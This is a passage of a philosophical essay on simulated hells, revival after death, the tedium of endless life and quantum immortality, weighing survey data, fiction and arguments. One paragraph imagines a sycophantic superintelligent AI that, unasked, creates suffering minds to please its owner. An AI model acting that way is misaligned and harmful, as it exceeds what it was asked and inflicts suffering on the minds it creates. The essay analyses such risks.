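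One reader noticed that in the unfiltered results, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal pain, and suspected that many people had not been paying attention. The researchers replied that those results included people they later removed, and that without them the 58% fell to 10%. The reader answered that if so many Chinese respondents were careless, those who passed the filter were probably also more careless than the British and Americans. The researchers then pointed out that people clicking at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the share who met them hardly changed without the attention checks.

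Someone answering at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever" and about a 99% chance of setting the last slider to at least 1%. The chance of doing all three is about 4%, well below the survey's figures. But a respondent in a hurry might also give these answers by seeing the words "evil people" and picking the harshest option every time, without thinking about what eternity means. It is also slightly odd that dropping the attention checks made so little difference, since random clickers should have pulled the results towards 4%.

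The respondents were online volunteers who weren't representative of their countries. On one recruitment platform, 39% of the Americans were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on another. The differences between countries are therefore weak evidence for any conclusion. The British and American figures are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that roughly one person in ten will consistently endorse an eternal hell on a questionnaire. Some of those people presumably already believe in hell and were expressing agreement with God's justice, which is very different from wanting to fund a simulated hell.

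### Fanaticism, sadism and spite

Most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and not forever. Althaus, Harris and colleagues worry about ideological fanatics, whom they define as people who are completely certain, divide humanity into the good and the irredeemably evil, and will use any means to win. Fanatics may think that everyone who disagrees with them deserves punishment, and that no punishment is too severe. In the survey, several measures of fanaticism correlated modestly (0.26 to 0.37) with wanting a hell.

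A commenter objected that people commit atrocities without much ideology, as the Mongols did in building their empire. One of the researchers replied that pure conquerors would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever. This seems right. Greed and ambition explain many massacres, but a ruler who only wants land gains nothing by keeping defeated enemies alive and in pain, so the desire to make people suffer forever is an unusual motive.

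A religious fanatic might build a hell to make scripture come true. The jihadist group Islamic State wasted resources holding Dabiq, a town of no strategic importance, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. But the researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and they expect most believers to consider the idea blasphemous, because Christianity and Islam both leave it to God to judge who belongs there. The danger comes from people who misread their religion or use it to excuse their own cruelty.

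The researchers also imagine a sycophantic superintelligent AI whose owner expects to go to paradise. His scripture says that the saved can watch the damned, so the AI, without being asked, creates damned people for him to watch. But Bentham's remark about hanging a dummy applies here too. An AI that aimed only to meet its owner's expectations could fill the hell with characters that have no minds. It would need real victims only if the owner or the AI cared whether the suffering was real.

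Secular people can have the same impulse. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in unending agony, although he says he would never want to act on it. A secular dictator might have a similar fantasy about traitors and be more willing to carry it out.

Another motive for wanting suffering is sadism, which *What is malevolence?* defines as a tendency to enjoy causing or watching other people's suffering. The paper cites experiments suggesting that sadists care whether the victim really suffers. A sadist would therefore not be satisfied with mindless characters that only acted as if they suffered, but would not need a particular conscious victim.

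Spite means harming others even though it also harms oneself. In a personality survey of more than 37,000 people, about 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would then receive two. Nearly 17% said they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Respondents may have been thinking of an ex-husband or a bully, and a punch is very different from eternal suffering. Still, the answers suggest that some people who wanted a hell would not be deterred by the expense alone.

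A hell could also begin as a threat. Someone who had a copy of a rival's mind might threaten to torture it unless the rival gave in. If the rival refused, they might carry out the threat so that their next one would be believed. The torturer wouldn't need to hate anyone or think the victim deserved it.

### Banks's *Surface Detail*

Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) is the best-known account of how simulated hells might come about. In its galaxy, people can record a mind and put it into a virtual world. Hibbert (2012) explains in a review, also titled *Surface Detail*, that so many societies had a hell in their religion that building one became common once people started moving into simulations. Some societies then sentenced people to spend time there. According to Physics Today's *Computing hell* (2013), supporters say the hells discourage bad behaviour, while opponents consider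 them a moral outrage.

The two sides agree to settle the matter with a war inside a simulation. *Russell Letson reviews Iain M. Banks* (2010) describes two reformers who enter their own people's hell to expose what happens there, and a soldier on the anti-hell side, which is losing. According to Strange Horizons, the anti-hell side first tries to hack the war, then conspires to destroy the real computers that run the hells.

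The novel is not evidence that any of this will happen. Details tend to make a story feel more likely, although each one makes it less likely. Banks is most useful on politics. His hells last because their opponents, many of whom have the power to attack, have agreed to a procedure that may let the hells continue. His account of why people would want hells is less useful. The blog It Doesn't Have To Be Right… (2010) complains that a senator defends them to one of the reformers with only "empty blustering". A real defender would probably have a doctrine he sincerely believed.

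### Why a small group could be enough

Nobody can build a simulated hell yet. If AI systems that don't copy any brain can be conscious, sadists may be able to build one long before retributivists, who need to copy or rebuild the particular person they want to punish. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) warn about malevolent people with access to any form of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society), not just brain emulation.

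A group with a small share of a civilisation's resources could build a very large hell. Suppose a future civilisation runs a quadrillion minds, and fanatics who control 1% of its resources spend 1% of their share on a hell. If running a mind there takes the same resources as running one elsewhere, the hell would hold 100 billion minds, nearly as many as the 117 billion people born so far.

Anyone who wanted to build a simulated hell would need to hold power for a long time, and AI could make that easier. Popular protest has brought down many governments, but Althaus, Harris and colleagues note that it has not overthrown the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. These regimes depended on police and guards, who could desert or rebel. A regime that used AI to police and guard would not have that weakness, and a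 dictator who uploaded himself might never die.

Other powers might not intervene to stop a simulated hell. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, but it can threaten enough damage to deter much richer countries. People may also hesitate to interfere with another culture's religion, or doubt that programs can suffer at all. They might not know the hell exists, because the data centre running it would look like any other from the outside.

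The chance that someone runs a simulated hell depends heavily on the number of independent powers. Suppose one ruler in ten wants a hell (about the rate among the British and American respondents), one in ten of those rulers would build it, and half of the builders would get away with it. Each power then has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% chance of running a hell. Only the first figure is based on data, and those data come from the public, not from rulers.

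| Equal, independent powers | Chance of at least one hell | Share of resources each power holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% |

In every row of the table, hell-builders control an average of 0.5% of all resources. Dividing power makes a hell somewhere more likely but limits how large any one hell can be. A single world government probably wouldn't build one, but if it did, nobody would be left to stop it. In January 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that several powers would share control of transformative AI. The chances in the table are for powers that decide separately. If they enforced a common ban, the chances in the lower rows would fall sharply.

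### Reasons to expect few hells or none

Endorsing a hell on a questionnaire takes little effort, and very few people who do so have ever tortured anyone. Large-scale cruelty has always required work and willing helpers. Althaus, Harris and colleagues reply that powerful AI could shrink the gap between saying and doing, because it would ask people what they wanted and then do it. They compare this to the crew who bombed Hiroshima, who probably could not have killed its inhabitants by hand. But this assumes that the AI obeys. If developers trained AI systems to refuse to create suffering minds, a would-be builder would again lack willing helpers, at least until someone removed the training.

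Punishment has also become less cruel. States once burned people alive or had them hanged, drawn and quartered in public, and most have stopped. Many Christians now believe that God will save everyone, or will destroy the wicked instead of tormenting them. But this trend can reverse quickly. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust. A group with permanent control over its territory would need only one such reversal to build a simulated hell.

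Few people with power seem to have aims like these. The researchers count only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatics also tend to weaken themselves by rejecting inconvenient evidence, quarrelling with possible allies and driving away talented people, as Nazi Germany did with its Jewish scientists.

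The cruellest regimes of the twentieth century couldn't have kept anyone in agony for a thousand years, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have done so given the option. They did kill most of the enemies they tortured, which might mean that they mainly wanted those people gone and would have had no interest in a simulated hell.

People who seek power may have somewhat stronger dark traits, such as callousness and spite, than average. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which candidates for German state parliaments scored about half a point higher than students on a five-point scale of these traits. This is very weak evidence that any politician wants an eternal hell, though it is a good reason to check what politicians do with their power.

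### Whether good worlds would outnumber hells

Some optimists find it hard to imagine a plausible future with fewer than a hundred flourishing societies for every simulated hell. They may well be right, since nearly everyone wants a good life for themselves and few people want a hell for others. But an s-risk depends on the total amount of suffering, not its share of all experience. The hell with 100 billion inmates would hold only one in 10,000 of all minds, yet it would contain far more suffering than all of history.

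The good worlds may or may not make up for the hells, depending on how heavily torment counts against happiness, as with a single revival. If torment counts 1,000 times as heavily and all the worlds are the same size, one hell outweighs a hundred good worlds ten times over. Many people would reject this weighing altogether, because the inmates gain nothing from other people's happiness.

Marta's risk depends on which worlds revive the dead. The builders of a retributive hell would seek out dead people, while the builders of many good worlds might prefer to create new minds. If there were a hundred good worlds for every hell, but only one good world in ten revived anybody and every hell did, the ratio for Marta would be ten to one. In the worst of the earlier examples, preservation was worthwhile only if she could expect more than fifty good revivals for every trap.

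### What would change the estimate

Further research on the wish for a hell would be cheap. Researchers could repeat the survey with representative samples and offer milder options, such as a long sentence that ends, painless destruction, or a fake hell that deters people without hurting anyone. They could also interview the most punitive respondents. One reader suggested having an AI talk to these people and gently argue for less suffering, to see how firmly they hold their views. The survey would be much less worrying if most of them changed their minds after a short conversation, and more worrying if they kept to their answers even after learning that the hell would deter nobody.

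Information about powerful people would be more useful than another survey of the public, but it is harder to get because rulers rarely answer surveys and would have good reason to lie. Their conduct may be a better guide. If a government kept prisoners alive just to prolong their pain, when it could have executed or released them, it would show a motive that is uncertain from twentieth-century history.

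Tests of AI systems could help show whether someone who wanted to build a simulated hell would have the means. Developers could check whether their models refuse to help create minds that suffer, and whether they still refuse after someone tries to retrain them. If scientists became confident that some AI could feel pain, how people then treated it would also be evidence. Widespread abuse for fun would suggest that people with sadistic desires will act on them when they have the opportunity.

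The risk would fall if governments recognised conscious programs as victims, banned their torture and let foreign inspectors examine large data centres. Inspectors would need a test for whether anyone inside a running program was suffering, and none exists.

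## Whether unending existence would be bad

Suppose Marta wakes in a pleasant town with her parents, her husband and a healthy body. Her host is kind and has no plans to switch her off. Bernard Williams thought that even a life like this would eventually stop being worth living, because it would go on too long.

### Williams's dilemma

Williams took his example from *The Makropulos Case*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at the physical age of 37 for 300 years. By the end she finds life so dull and empty that she refuses another dose and soon dies. Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

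The argument depends on categorical desires, which give people a reason to stay alive. Marta might want to see her grandchildren grow up, or to finish writing a history of her school. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time, Marta will either satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she has now.
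2. She will then either have no categorical desires and be intolerably bored, or have new ones.
3. If she is that bored, she has no reason to go on living.
4. If all her desires are new, her life will be so foreign to her present self that she has no reason now to want it.
5. So there is some future time beyond which Marta now has no reason to live.

The conclusion doesn't imply that Elina should have died at 80, and it leaves open whether the time to die comes after 300 years or 300,000.

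### Whether interests run out

Some projects can never be finished. By the time someone had read every novel, people would have written more. Pereira and Timmerman list other examples from the literature, including the pursuit of justice and a musician who masters every instrument and then starts inventing new ones. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replies that a project can lose its appeal even if it is never finished. Someone who has seen billions of great paintings may not be excited by another, even if it is new to her.

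John Martin Fischer, the best-known defender of endless life, answers by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Climbing Everest might be worth doing only once, but people enjoy a favourite song again and again if they don't play it on a loop. Someone who rotated through 1,000 favourite pieces of music, one each evening, would hear each piece about every 2.7 years.

Over a million years Marta would still hear each piece about 365,000 times, so Fischer's argument requires each piece to regain its full appeal between hearings. This kind of recovery seems likely for food, sleep and sex, because the body renews those desires, but less likely for a detective story. Love and friendship are his strongest examples. He and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin think it absurd to say that after some number of close relationships, another could add nothing to a life. They also distinguish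 desires about oneself from desires about others, such as wanting one's child to enjoy a biscuit. Marta would have new desires about others as long as there were new people to care about.

Williams had asked for a life in which boredom was unthinkable. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's reply that this is too strict, since nobody demands it of an ordinary life. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine goes further and argues that endless life could be worth choosing even without any projects. It compares such a life to a dull transatlantic flight, on which passengers do crosswords and look forward to mediocre meals, and hardly anyone wishes the plane would explode. This is a fair reply to the claim that boredom is worse than death, but passengers tolerate the flight partly because they know it will end.

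### Whether new interests make a new person

If Marta does find new interests, she risks changing so much that she seems like a different person. Pereira and Timmerman describe a case from McMahan in which a twenty-year-old will die within five years unless she takes a cure. The cure would give her about sixty more happy years, but it would change her personality so much that she would love the music she now hates and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse, which suggests that a long and happy future isn't enough if it seems to belong to someone else.

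Unlike the cure, which works suddenly, a long life would change Marta slowly. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, which overlap although none runs the whole length. Marya Schechtman replies that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. If Marta knew she would gradually turn into a political extremist, the slowness would not reassure her.

I think David Benatar makes the best objection. A six-year-old who wants to be a footballer has none of the desires she will have as a philosopher of forty, and might find that future baffling. Yet she clearly has reason to grow up. Williams's defenders need to explain why radical change would remove an adult's reason to live to 400 when it doesn't remove a child's reason to live to forty. An adult, unlike a child, already has settled values to lose, but this would justify Marta in refusing only some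 changes.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's argument, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How much this matters depends on how bad it would be to lose the bet. If Marta could end her existence when she had had enough, she would lose very little by trying.

### Scheffler on deadlines

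The philosopher Samuel Scheffler partly agrees with Williams, but for a different reason. According to the think tank IEET, Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* that things in human life can have value only if time is scarce. On this view, Marta's decision to spend a Saturday with her daughter meant something because her Saturdays were limited. In the essay *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that we need death to stay confident that our activities are worthwhile, but that it is still reasonable to fear it.

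But opportunities can be scarce even without death. Marta's daughter was seven for only one year, and an immortal mother who missed that year could never get it back. Scheffler's argument also seems too strong. If the nearness of death gives Saturdays their value, doubling everyone's lifespan should make each Saturday worth less, yet few people would refuse an extra eighty healthy years for that reason.

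The argument is more troubling in a digital world, where a host could remove other kinds of scarcity too. If Marta could restore a saved copy of her town whenever she regretted something, she could relive her daughter's seventh year as often as she liked. Her host could prevent this by not letting anyone rewind.

A related worry is that an endless life never becomes a finished whole. *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) argues that if meaning belongs to a life as a whole, it is hard to claim that immortal lives would be recognisably human. Marta could still complete parts of her life, such as a career or a friendship, but that would not satisfy someone who thinks a life must end to have meaning.

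### Editing boredom, memory and desire

Revivers could also change the parts of Marta that make endless life difficult. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose and human nature is fully malleable. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with "shallow" utopias, which still have scarcity and sickness but handle them better. According to The Independent, even leisure becomes redundant in Bostrom's most distant future, because brain technology can supply pleasure or satisfaction directly.

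One answer to Williams would not apply in a solved world. Thaddeus Metz argues that Mother Teresa's life would have been meaningful even if every minute of her work had bored her, because she helped so many people. If nobody needed help, Marta couldn't make up for her boredom this way.

Marta's host could switch off her boredom, and she might then read the same page contentedly for a thousand years. This would prevent the misery Williams described, but boredom also helps people notice when they have nothing more to gain from an activity. Without it, she would have less reason to look for anything better, and a lazy host could leave her in one room. A milder edit that let boredom fade after a rest would make more pleasures repeatable in Fischer's sense.

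The host could instead trim Marta's memories. Christopher Belshaw points out that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring partly because you remember the other nineteen. If Marta kept only her latest hundred years of memories and reread a favourite novel every fifty years, she would read it 20,000 times in a million years and never remember more than two earlier readings. Roy Perrett finds such a life "nauseating", because anyone living it would keep losing track of her own progress. That objection is serious for a scientist who makes the same discovery every century, but much less so for someone enjoying dinner. Jernberg, who hosts a philosophy podcast on death, similarly thinks that repetition can't use up the value of things that are good in themselves, though an endless life would lack many goods that mortals enjoy.

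A bigger problem is that Marta would soon forget her first life, including her wedding and her daughter's childhood. She could ask the host to protect those memories. Without that protection, she would forget much as people already do when they age, and this need not end her existence according to theories of personal identity based on psychological continuity.

Renewing Marta's desires would change her more deeply. Suppose the host replaces 1% of them each decade, which she would barely notice. After 1,000 years she would have 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the desires she started with, and after 10,000 years about 0.004%. Any steady rate of replacement would eventually leave almost none. She could exempt the desires she cares about most, but she might then tire of them.

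Editing therefore doesn't remove Williams's dilemma, though it would let Marta choose how much sameness to give up for novelty. She might keep her love for her family and her sense of humour, and let her hobbies change every few centuries. If she eventually turned into someone quite different, that person could still be happy, but Marta would have lost roughly what she would have lost by dying, only much later and without pain. If the host chose the edits, however, the host could renew her desire to live whenever that desire faded, and her wish to stay would no longer be evidence that her life was good for her.

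Starting again is another way to avoid tedium. Steinhart (2017) suggests in *Digital Afterlives* that a program could rerun a person's life with edited circumstances, and quotes Benjamin Franklin's wish for a second edition in which he could "correct some faults of the first". The second Marta would have no memory of the first, so everything would be new to her. Steinhart denies that anyone stays the same person through time even in ordinary life, so the break doesn't trouble him. A woman who wanted to continue her own life might see the second edition as another person's life.

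### Why a mind of fixed size must repeat itself

Another problem is that an endless life would eventually repeat itself if the computer running it had a fixed amount of memory, was deterministic and received no outside input. A computer with *N* bits of memory has 2*ᴺ* possible states, and under these conditions each state determines the next. After at most 2*ᴺ* steps, the computer must return to an earlier state, and it would then repeat the same sequence forever.

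For example, a world of three bits has 2³ = 8 possible states. At each step, the computer drops the left bit, moves the other two one place left, and writes the opposite of the old middle bit on the right.

| Step | State |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 |
| 2 | 011 |
| 3 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 001 |
| 6 | 011 |

At step 5 the world returns to its state at step 1, so it repeats the same four states from then on. It never gets back to 000, and it never reaches 010, 101 or 111.

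The program is forced to repeat only if its whole state matches an earlier one. Marta can drink tea in the same kitchen many times without being in a loop, as long as something in her memory or her world has changed. Reaching a loop would also take an extraordinarily long time. Steinhart cites estimates that a human body contains from 10²⁶ bits of information to a maximum of 10⁴⁵. Even with the lower figure, the number of possible states has about 3 × 10²⁵ digits. At a trillion steps a second, the number of years needed to go through them all would have only about twenty fewer digits. Some programs would loop much sooner, especially if a host reset the town every night, but the hardware would probably wear out before a well-designed program looped.

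Random inputs could break the exact loop, because the same state could then lead to different futures, but they wouldn't prevent all repetition. A mind of fixed size can have only a finite number of different days, so in an endless life at least one of them must recur infinitely often.

Adding memory would prevent this repetition. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so a 100-bit calendar could count about 10³⁰ steps without repeating a date. But Marta's mind would also have to keep growing for her to keep having new thoughts. Steinhart's *Your Digital Afterlives* describes future bodies whose powers double with each generation until they become infinite and can play chess on an infinite board. He accepts that no upload in our universe could last that long, because the universe will run down. His endless lives depend instead on an infinite series of ever better computers,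 which he calls digital gods. This is a metaphysical theory, not something Marta's revivers could build. Unlimited growth would also raise Williams's problem again, since a mind with a billion times Marta's memory might have little in common with a retired schoolteacher.

### Whether unnoticed repetition is bad

Marta could never notice the loop, because if she remembered an earlier pass, her memory would be different and the state would not have repeated. Every pass would feel like the first, so the loop couldn't bore her more than the first pass did.

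If identical brain states produce separate experiences, as Bostrom argues, then each time Marta repeats a happy million years, she gains another happy million years, including the griefs in them. If the repeats add no experience, her endless life is worth no more than a finite one.

The repetition seems worse if a good life includes achieving things as well as enjoying them. In each pass Marta would finish her history of the school, then struggle with the opening chapter again in the next. An observer might reasonably say that she had stopped making progress, though someone who values only experience would have no reason to object to the repetition.

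A loop would also make Marta's right to leave useless. If she completed one pass without asking to stop, she would never ask, because she would make the same choices every time. Somebody outside would have to notice the repetition and tell her.

### Endless life with and without an exit

So far "endless life" has covered three cases that are very different for the person living them. Marta might live for a million years and then die. She might live with no fixed end but be able to stop whenever she chose. Or she might be unable to stop.

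Many arguments against immortality have little force against a very long life. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) discusses the argument that boredom would be unavoidable even in lives that were just much longer than ours. Elina's story gives that argument little support, because she lived for three centuries before she stopped. If such lives did end in tedium, that would be a reason to let people die once they were tired of living, but it would not be a good reason for everyone to die at eighty.

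Thomas Nagel imagines choosing each week between another healthy week and a painless death, and says he would take the week. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the same answer for every week, and calls this equivalent to choosing to live forever. The two are not quite equivalent, because someone who commits herself to eternity has to be right in advance about every future week, without the weekly chance to change her mind.

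The chance that an unending life will turn out badly accumulates over time. Suppose Marta has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of falling into a misery that never lifts.

| Years lived | Chance that permanent misery has begun |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

If Marta had an exit, the misery could end soon after it began. Otherwise it would last forever, and its chance of happening would approach 100% over an endless life if the risk stayed constant. If the risk halved every century, her total risk would never rise above about 0.2%. But her host would have to keep making her safer forever, and a single failure could leave her in permanent misery.

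The strongest reason to fear an endless life is that nobody could end it if it became bad. Even optimists about immortality seem to share this fear. In the podcast episode *We Should Want Immortality (2024)*, Fischer prefers radical life extension to true immortality because it leaves an exit. Story's trap situations are so bad because they have no exit. The fear also doesn't depend on Williams being right. Marta might enjoy herself for a billion years and then suffer an accident to her mind that no one knows how to repair.

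Fischer distinguishes "medical" from "true" immortality by what can still harm a person. Jernberg criticises this distinction and proposes that somebody is immortal if they never die. This definition is neater, but it counts Marta as immortal whether she stays forever by choice or because her host won't let her go.

An exit could also end lives that were worth continuing. If Marta had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a passing despair in which she would press the button, an instant exit would end her life after about 10,000 years on average. If she had to repeat the request a year later, and such moods came independently, the chance of two in a row would be 1 in 100 million. A year is far too long to make someone in agony wait, but her host could relieve the pain meanwhile, or shorten the wait if it couldn't.

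Being able to choose when to die would also bring burdens. Hardly anyone in Marta's town would die without deciding to, so people might feel guilty about leaving their families, and a host short of computing power might encourage them to die. A long pause would suit some people better than deletion. For those who did want to end their existence, the host would have to delete every saved copy and be unable to edit away their wish to die. Even that might not be enough if people survive in other quantum branches whether they want to or not.

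## Quantum and big-world immortality

Deleting every saved copy of Marta would not end her experience if a version of her went on living somewhere else. Some physicists and philosophers have argued that a version always does. If they are right, her first death in 2026 didn't end her experience either, whether or not anyone revives her.

### Many worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a system such as an atom by a quantum state. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains that this state changes in a completely predictable way while nobody interferes with the atom, but gives only the probability of each result when somebody measures it. Physicists find each probability by squaring a number called the amplitude, which is known as the Born rule. If the amplitude is 0.6 for "decayed" and 0.8 for "not decayed", a measurement has a 36% chance of finding the atom decayed and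 a 64% chance of finding it intact.

Experiments with particles suggest that the atom's state does more than record our ignorance of whether it has decayed. Particles fired at a barrier with two slits behave as though both possible routes were real. Suppose the part of the state passing through each slit has an amplitude of size 0.3 at some spot on the far side. If each particle took one route and we just didn't know which, the probability of finding it at that spot would be 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. In fact the amplitudes combine before they are squared, so the probability can be anything from zero, if they cancel, to 0.6² = 0.36, if they reinforce each other.

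Many textbooks add that a measurement makes the state collapse to a single result. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the state never collapses. A detector is also made of atoms, so after the measurement it is in a state that includes both results, and so is the person who reads it. One version of the person sees "decayed" and the other sees "not decayed". The two versions no longer affect each other, so each in effect lives in a separate world, or branch. The measure of a branch is its squared amplitude, here 0.36 or 0.64.

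Wallace argues that modern quantum mechanics implies this many-worlds interpretation, and that its rivals can't yet reproduce all of the theory's successful predictions. Most physicists are not convinced. In a survey published in 2025, 15% favoured many worlds and 36% preferred the older Copenhagen interpretation. Some critics doubt that Everett's followers can explain why squared amplitudes should act as probabilities when every result occurs, an objection that matters a great deal for quantum immortality.

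### The argument for always surviving

Suppose Marta died of a heart attack, and that quantum events in her blood and heart muscle affected whether it killed her. The argument that she should have expected to survive goes as follows:

1. Every outcome that quantum mechanics allows occurs in some branch.
2. However ill Marta is, at least one allowed outcome leaves her conscious a moment later.
3. She can't experience the branches in which she is dead.
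4. So she should expect to find herself alive, however unlikely that looks to her doctors.

According to Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, Everett himself believed in quantum immortality, possibly as early as 1957, but never publicised the idea. Its best-known philosophical treatment is "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a lecture David Lewis gave in June 2001, a few months before he died. The title refers to Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment about a cat whose life depends on whether an atom decays. Lewis argued that if many-worlds is true, the cat should disregard the branches where it dies when forming its expectations, because there is no experience of being dead.

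Lewis had held a similar view for forty years. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* traces it to a magazine story he read around 1960, about a company that claimed to transport its customers but duplicated them and killed the originals. Lewis thought this wasn't very wicked, provided the killing was painless, since each customer could look forward to arriving. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote in a letter. "Who needs two?" But he did not believe the many-worlds interpretation, and he thought its implications for survival were a reason to hope it was false.

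Even if quantum immortality is true, other people can still see Marta die. If the heart attack kills her in branches with nine-tenths of the measure, her daughter arranges a funeral in all of those branches. Everyone would see other people die at the usual rates and find only themselves living on, so other people's deaths are not evidence against quantum immortality.

### The version that needs only a big universe

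A similar argument works without quantum branching. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) treats quantum immortality as one case of "multiverse immortality", which requires a large enough universe and a theory of identity on which an exact copy of a person is that person.

Many cosmologists think space may extend far beyond what we can see, perhaps infinitely. A human mind holds a finite amount of information, so in a sufficiently large and varied universe every possible mind should occur many times. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that the nearest exact copy of any given person is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. A copy that matched Marta in every respect would probably die when she did, so she needs one with the same mind but healthier arteries. It would have the same memories and the same chest pain, but indigestion would be causing the pain.

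This version relies more on a disputed view of identity. In a quantum branch, the surviving Marta developed from the earlier one, so even someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken causal process could accept that Marta has survived. The distant copy has no causal connection with the Marta in the hospital and would have existed even if she had never lived, much like a match from Almond's random generator.

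| What survival requires | Many worlds is true | Only a big universe | Only the visible universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same information | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unbroken causal process | Yes | No | No |

"Yes" in the table, which follows Turchin, means that some version of Marta always continues. He thinks the uncertainty is too large for a precise estimate and uses 50% as an illustrative probability. The universe must also be varied enough to contain an escape from every danger. He suggests that if a spacecraft were falling into the Sun, aliens might arrive in time to save the pilot, or more likely the pilot would wake up and find it had been a dream.

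### Lewis's grim corollary

If Marta always survives, it matters what condition she survives in. Lewis thought most of the branches in which people escape death leave them damaged, and that someone who kept escaping it would grow steadily more damaged without ever dying. He called this a terrifying corollary. Suppose that the heart attack has these outcomes, by measure:

| Outcome | Share of all branches | Share of surviving branches |
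|---|---|---|
| Marta dies | 90% | none |
| She survives with an injury | 9.9% | 99% |
| She survives unharmed | 0.1% | 1% |

If she ignores the branches where she dies, she should be 99% sure of waking up injured. As she ages she will have other illnesses, and in most of the remaining branches each one will leave her in slightly worse health.

But the figure of 99% describes only the first moments after the heart attack. People with serious injuries are more likely to die later, so their share of the survivors can shrink. Suppose an injured Marta has a 50% chance of living through each following year, and an unharmed Marta has a 99% chance. After five years, 76% of the surviving branches contain an injured Marta, and after ten years only 10% do. If her injury is more stable and the injured Marta has a 95% chance each year, 98% of the surviving branches still contain an injured Marta after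 twenty years. The corollary is therefore most worrying for conditions that cause misery without shortening life much. Even the unharmed Marta will eventually reach 110, though, and without better medicine she will then be in poor health in every branch where she is still alive.

The philosopher István Aranyosi gives a more hopeful answer in *Should we fear quantum torment?* (2012). He accepts that the argument makes survival certain but denies that people should expect endless torment. He argues that consciousness has to continue, not merely life. If Marta is in a permanent coma in some branch, she is alive but doesn't experience anything, so she should leave that branch out just as she leaves out the branches where she is dead. The important division between branches then comes before she would lose consciousness, and he thinks she should mostly expect to avoid the danger. He adds that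 severe brain damage reduces the ability to suffer, and that people who emerge from comas often have amnesia. At worst, he expects an eternity spent almost entirely unconscious, with very brief moments of awareness.

How much the reply helps depends on what share of injured survivors are permanently unconscious. If Marta were permanently unconscious in 9% of all branches, out of the 9.9% in which she survives injured, she would be conscious and injured in 0.9% and unharmed in 0.1%. She would still have a 90% chance of finding herself injured. Turchin also points out that cancer, paralysis and depression can last a long time without ending consciousness.

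A different reply uses Nozick's closest-continuer theory. After many improbable escapes from death, a survivor with a ruined mind may be too unlike Marta to count as her, so Marta needn't expect to live that survivor's life. This reply works best against the fear of losing her memory and personality. It is much less comforting if her mind stays intact while her body is in constant pain, because that survivor would be a very close continuer of her.

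Tegmark, who helped to popularise quantum immortality in the 1990s, later objected that dying is gradual. The argument depends on a person being fully conscious at one moment and gone the next. In most deaths, awareness, memory and speed of thought decline over minutes or months. At each stage Marta has a likely next moment in which she is slightly less aware, so she never reaches a point where she can stay conscious only through a miraculous recovery. Her experience could fade until none was left.

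This may be the best reason to doubt that the argument applies to ordinary deaths. If it did, it would seem to imply that nobody could fall asleep, since nobody experiences dreamless sleep. A defender can answer that a sleeper's next experience is waking up, and that a dying person's next experience might likewise be a recovery in some distant branch. But then Marta needs more than an unbroken series of moments, because a later, healthier mind must also count as the continuation of one that had almost faded away.

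### Why measure should guide expectation

The main objection is that "Marta should expect to survive" doesn't follow from "some version of Marta survives". In ordinary quantum experiments, people who believe in many worlds expect a result with a measure of 99% much more than one with a measure of 1%, although both occur. If they didn't, they would have no reason to trust the experiments that support quantum mechanics. On this view, the same rule should apply to life-and-death cases. Each time Marta faces a 90% chance of death, the measure of the branches that contain her falls to a tenth of what it was, so after six such escapes it is a millionth of its original value.

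The philosopher David Papineau, who is sympathetic to many-worlds, compares two rules for making decisions. Under the first, Marta weighs each outcome by its probability but considers only her living successors. Under the second, she also includes the outcomes she does not survive, weighted in the same way. Suppose treatment A is certain to save her but leaves her with a mild ache, and treatment B cures her completely in half the branches and kills her in the rest. She values perfect health at 100, life with the ache at 90 and death at 0.

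| Rule | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Count every branch | 90 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 |
| Count only survivors | 90 | 100 |

Under the survivors-only rule, she should accept an even chance of death to avoid a mild ache. She should choose A under the other rule, as she would if there were only one world.

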